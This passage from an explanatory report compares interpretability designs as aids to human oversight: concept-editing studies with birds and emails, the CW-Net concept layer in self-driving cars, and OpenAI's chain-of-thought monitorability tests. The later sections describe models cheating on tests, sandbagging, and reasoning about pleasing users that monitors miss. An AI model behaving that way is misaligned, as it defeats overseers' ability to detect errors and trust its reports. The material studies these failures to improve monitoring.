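About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). Across the whole group, participants changed 33% of the bird concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If the people who never edited saw a typical share of wrong concepts, the others corrected about half of the wrong bird concepts they saw.

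These edits were associated with better answers only in the bird study. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people gain most when the task is hard for them but the concepts are easy to recognise. A sparrow's white throat is easy to see, for example, but people may disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure".

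When the researchers left out the people who never edited a bird concept, accuracy in the editing group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But people who chose to use the controls may have been more careful from the start. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference, since leaving out the same kind of participant did not improve the email results. Their argument is only partly convincing, because careful people may have a larger advantage with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails, which most people already know how to judge. Comparing the full groups avoids this problem and shows the smaller difference of four points.

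Other features of the bird study could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers chose photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, which made errors easier to spot than in ordinary photographs. They also excluded 209 of 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. The group without help had by far the most failures, so its remaining members may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study understates how much the model helped.

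Participants who edited concepts also rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. An overseer who has just found several wrong concepts has good reason to be less impressed. A lower opinion of the model could be harmful if it led overseers to reject correct answers, but in the bird study, participants who edited concepts accepted 91% of the model's correct answers.

These results partly address the concern raised by the flat-price experiments. The two kinds of display let people check different things. The weights in the flat-price model applied to every flat, and nothing on the screen was false about the particular flat being priced. A wrong concept is a false statement about the bird in front of the user, and she can see that it is false. If the concepts are all correct but the predictor weighs them badly, she again has no false statement to find. In the email study,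 showing concepts helped people reject wrong answers. In the bird study, showing concepts without letting people edit them seems not to have helped with this at all.

Neither study tested experts, such as the radiologists who might use the X-ray model. According to Bogani and colleagues, an earlier study by Furby and others did recruit people with dermatology expertise. But all of them could edit the concepts, so the study could not separate the effect of the concepts from that of having a model's answer.

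### A concept layer in a working car

People who supervise a self-driving car have seconds to spot a mistake, and they watch a stream of decisions rather than single photographs. CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is meant to give them readable concepts while the car is moving. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the driving company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026.

A learned driving planner turns camera and laser data into an internal summary of the scene, then uses the summary to choose a path. Between these two steps, CW-Net turns the summary into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which the final stage uses to score possible paths. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. They also trained it to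 imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse.

Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of top driving algorithms by less than 1%. But a short list of named concepts leaves out much of what a driver needs, such as exactly how far away a cyclist is. To drive this well, CW-Net may therefore be using information that the names don't describe, through either concept leakage or other inputs to the final stage.

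Tomov writes that the explanations are "directly determining driving behavior". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* attributes that role only to the system's main architecture. A parallel variant runs the concept classifier beside the planner. In a design like that, the concepts work like a probe, and editing them would not change the car's path, so the variant is not inspectable by construction.

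### Stopping for the wrong reason

In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Like the hospital robot's false belief that a corridor was clear, this reason was false but still useful, because an investigator could stop examining the cone and look for what the planner was mistaking for a vehicle.

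In another test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low, which made the driver more cautious. Later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information. The planner had been choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

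This is the best example in these studies of a readable reason revealing an error that could not be seen from behaviour alone. Someone who watched only the car would have seen it correctly stop for a cyclist and might have trusted it to do so at a higher speed.

The case also shows a limit of the design. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but here the emergency system triggered the braking, and CW-Net does not explain that system. A driver therefore needs to know which system is in control before she can use the display to explain what the car is doing.

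The low cyclist value was also only a clue. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results include errors in concept classification, so the classifier could have missed a cyclist that the planner was taking into account. The researchers needed the later analysis to rule this out. An overseer can be more cautious before that analysis is done, but an engineer should wait for it before rewriting the planner.

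### Predicting the next move

The researchers also ran online studies to test whether the concepts helped people predict what a car would do. One included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. In another, the researchers analysed answers from 99 participants who had passed attention checks, and compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. MIT News reports that people's predictions improved significantly. In the larger study, predictions of surprising events improved too.

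Showing people speed and steering is a better comparison than showing them an empty screen, because any extra information might make them pay closer attention. But a person was driving the car when the larger study's public-road scenes were recorded, so the study doesn't show whether someone in a moving car would notice that the planner was about to make a mistake and take over in time.

In the flat-price experiments, seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output but made them worse at catching its mistakes, which is a reason for caution. Driving may be different, because a safety driver knows that the planner ought to brake for a cyclist. If she correctly predicts that it won't, she has already found the error. Someone estimating the price of a flat can predict the model's answer exactly without knowing the right one.

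The researchers have not shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. They call it a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and a display in an ordinary car would have to avoid distracting the driver.

### When a robot should explain itself

One way to reduce distraction is to explain only some actions. In their study of the BDI robot that tidies a kitchen, Wang, Calandra and Klös asked people when they would want an explanation and what it should contain. People wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and preferred short ones that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that led to it. The robot accordingly explains only actions that its user would not expect.

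Explaining only surprising actions would probably make the robot less annoying, but it could hide errors, as in the example of the car and the cyclist. Nobody is surprised when a car stops for a cyclist, so the car would have offered no explanation, and the safety driver would have kept trusting the planner. An overseer looking for errors also needs to see the reasons for some ordinary actions, perhaps chosen at random. The system could also alert her when an expected reason is missing, such as when the car stops near a cyclist while "close to cyclist" is low.

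The survey measured what people wanted from explanations, not whether they could find mistakes planted in the robot's beliefs or plans. Winikoff's later experiment, which measured trust and perceived understanding, found no clear benefit from BDI explanations. A BDI log might be very good for finding errors, but these studies don't test that.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

A monitoring model can read every reason, including the ones behind unsurprising actions, without losing interest as a person might. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the company's research on how much this reading helps. It describes 13 tests in 24 settings, which ask a monitor about the behaviour of another model. They are of three kinds:

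- An intervention test changes something, such as adding a hint to a question, and asks whether the change affected the model's answer.
- A process test uses a problem with only a few known solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and asks which one the model used.
- An outcome test asks about something measurable in the result, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

The researchers compared monitors that read only the chain of thought with monitors that saw only the actions and final answer. The monitors that read the chain of thought were substantially more effective in almost every setting.

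Part of this advantage comes from the choice of test questions. Suppose a user hints that the answer is B, and the model answers B. The answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied the hint, so a monitor that can't see the reasoning can only guess. In an outcome test, a cheating program may contain evidence, such as a line that makes every check pass, so a monitor that sees only actions has a better chance of catching the cheating.

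The advantage also depends on how long the model and the monitor reason. Models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. When the researchers gave monitors of OpenAI's o4-mini more time to reason, those that could read its chain of thought improved faster than those that couldn't.

Monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether they can detect a model's reasoning about pleasing the user. A model has little need to write this reasoning down. The other models tested, including GPT-5 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also predate GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

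OpenAI found that asking a model about its answer afterwards, with a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", could give a monitor more information. The model responds with its original reasoning still in view and produces a new chain of thought along with the new answer. Access to the new chain helped the monitor more than the new answer alone, which suggests that the chains contained relevant information missing from the answers. The questions helped most when the original chain was short. A developer could save computation by asking them only in suspicious cases. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

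### Scoring a monitor

A monitor that flags everything will catch every error, so a score has to penalise false alarms too. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The people in the sparrow study were also acting as monitors. Those who could edit concepts rejected 60% of the model's wrong answers and accepted 89% of its right ones, for a score of 0.60 × 0.89, or 0.53. Those who saw only the model's answers would score about 0.55 × 0.85, or 0.47. The gain from editable concepts was therefore modest, though these scores can't be compared with those of language models on other tasks.

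Another difficulty with intervention tests is that researchers must first know whether the intervention had any effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in their original method for checking this. They ask each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 15 times with the hint and 12 times without. The difference of three could easily be chance, but the original method kept every question with a positive difference and would treat three of the 15 answers as due to the hint. If the hint had no effect, the monitor would be marked down for failing to find an influence that did not exist.

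The new method divides the answers at random, so that one group has 18 with the hint and 18 without, and the other has 12 of each. It keeps a question only if, in the larger group,

rate with hint − rate without hint > 1.96 × standard error

where the standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. When the rates are near one half, the hint has to change about six answers out of 18. The researchers then calculate the monitor's score from the smaller group. If they used the same answers for both steps, they would tend to keep questions where luck had made the effect look large, and would then overestimate it.

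This correction changed the researchers' conclusion from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The model had seemed to become harder to monitor late in training, but it often wasn't sandbagging, and the monitor was marked wrong for not detecting it. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the filter after about step 600, so the researchers no longer report a score for that period.

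### Useful reasons with gaps

A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought omits a real step, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. They therefore measure whether a monitor can predict the behaviour that matters, and care about unfaithful reasoning only where it makes that prediction harder.

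This is a sensible standard for catching errors, but how well it works depends on what the reasoning omits and who is reading it. A monitor can fill in a missing step such as 2 × 2 = 4, but not a hint from a professor that it never saw. If the model's reasoning also contains a plausible argument for the same answer, the monitor has little reason to look for another cause.

People can also miss errors that involve concepts the model doesn't list. Someone who knows that sparrows can have striped chests can correct the model when it gets that concept wrong, but it may take an expert to notice that an important concept is missing from the list. The safety driver noticed the low cyclist value only because "close to cyclist" was on CW-Net's list. If the designers had left it off, the car would still have stopped, but the display would not have shown the problem.

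### No common test

None of these studies compares all four designs on one task. Their results can't be compared directly, because people looking at sparrows judged answers, people in the driving studies predicted a car's behaviour, and OpenAI's monitors answered questions about another model. None of the studies tested whether people notice a wrong goal in a planning file or a bad argument in a scored debate, although both designs rely on someone noticing these errors.

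The hospital robot would suit such a comparison. Researchers could build four versions of it: a BDI agent, one with a neurosymbolic planner, one with a layer of named concepts and one that gives a written rationale. A fifth could use an opaque network with a post-hoc explanation. Every version would be given the same mistakes, such as a camera that reports an icy yard as clear. Participants would watch each robot and decide when to stop it, and the researchers would count both the mistakes they caught and the safe deliveries they interrupted. The researchers would also need to record any faults that model checking had removed from the BDI agent, since participants would not see those.
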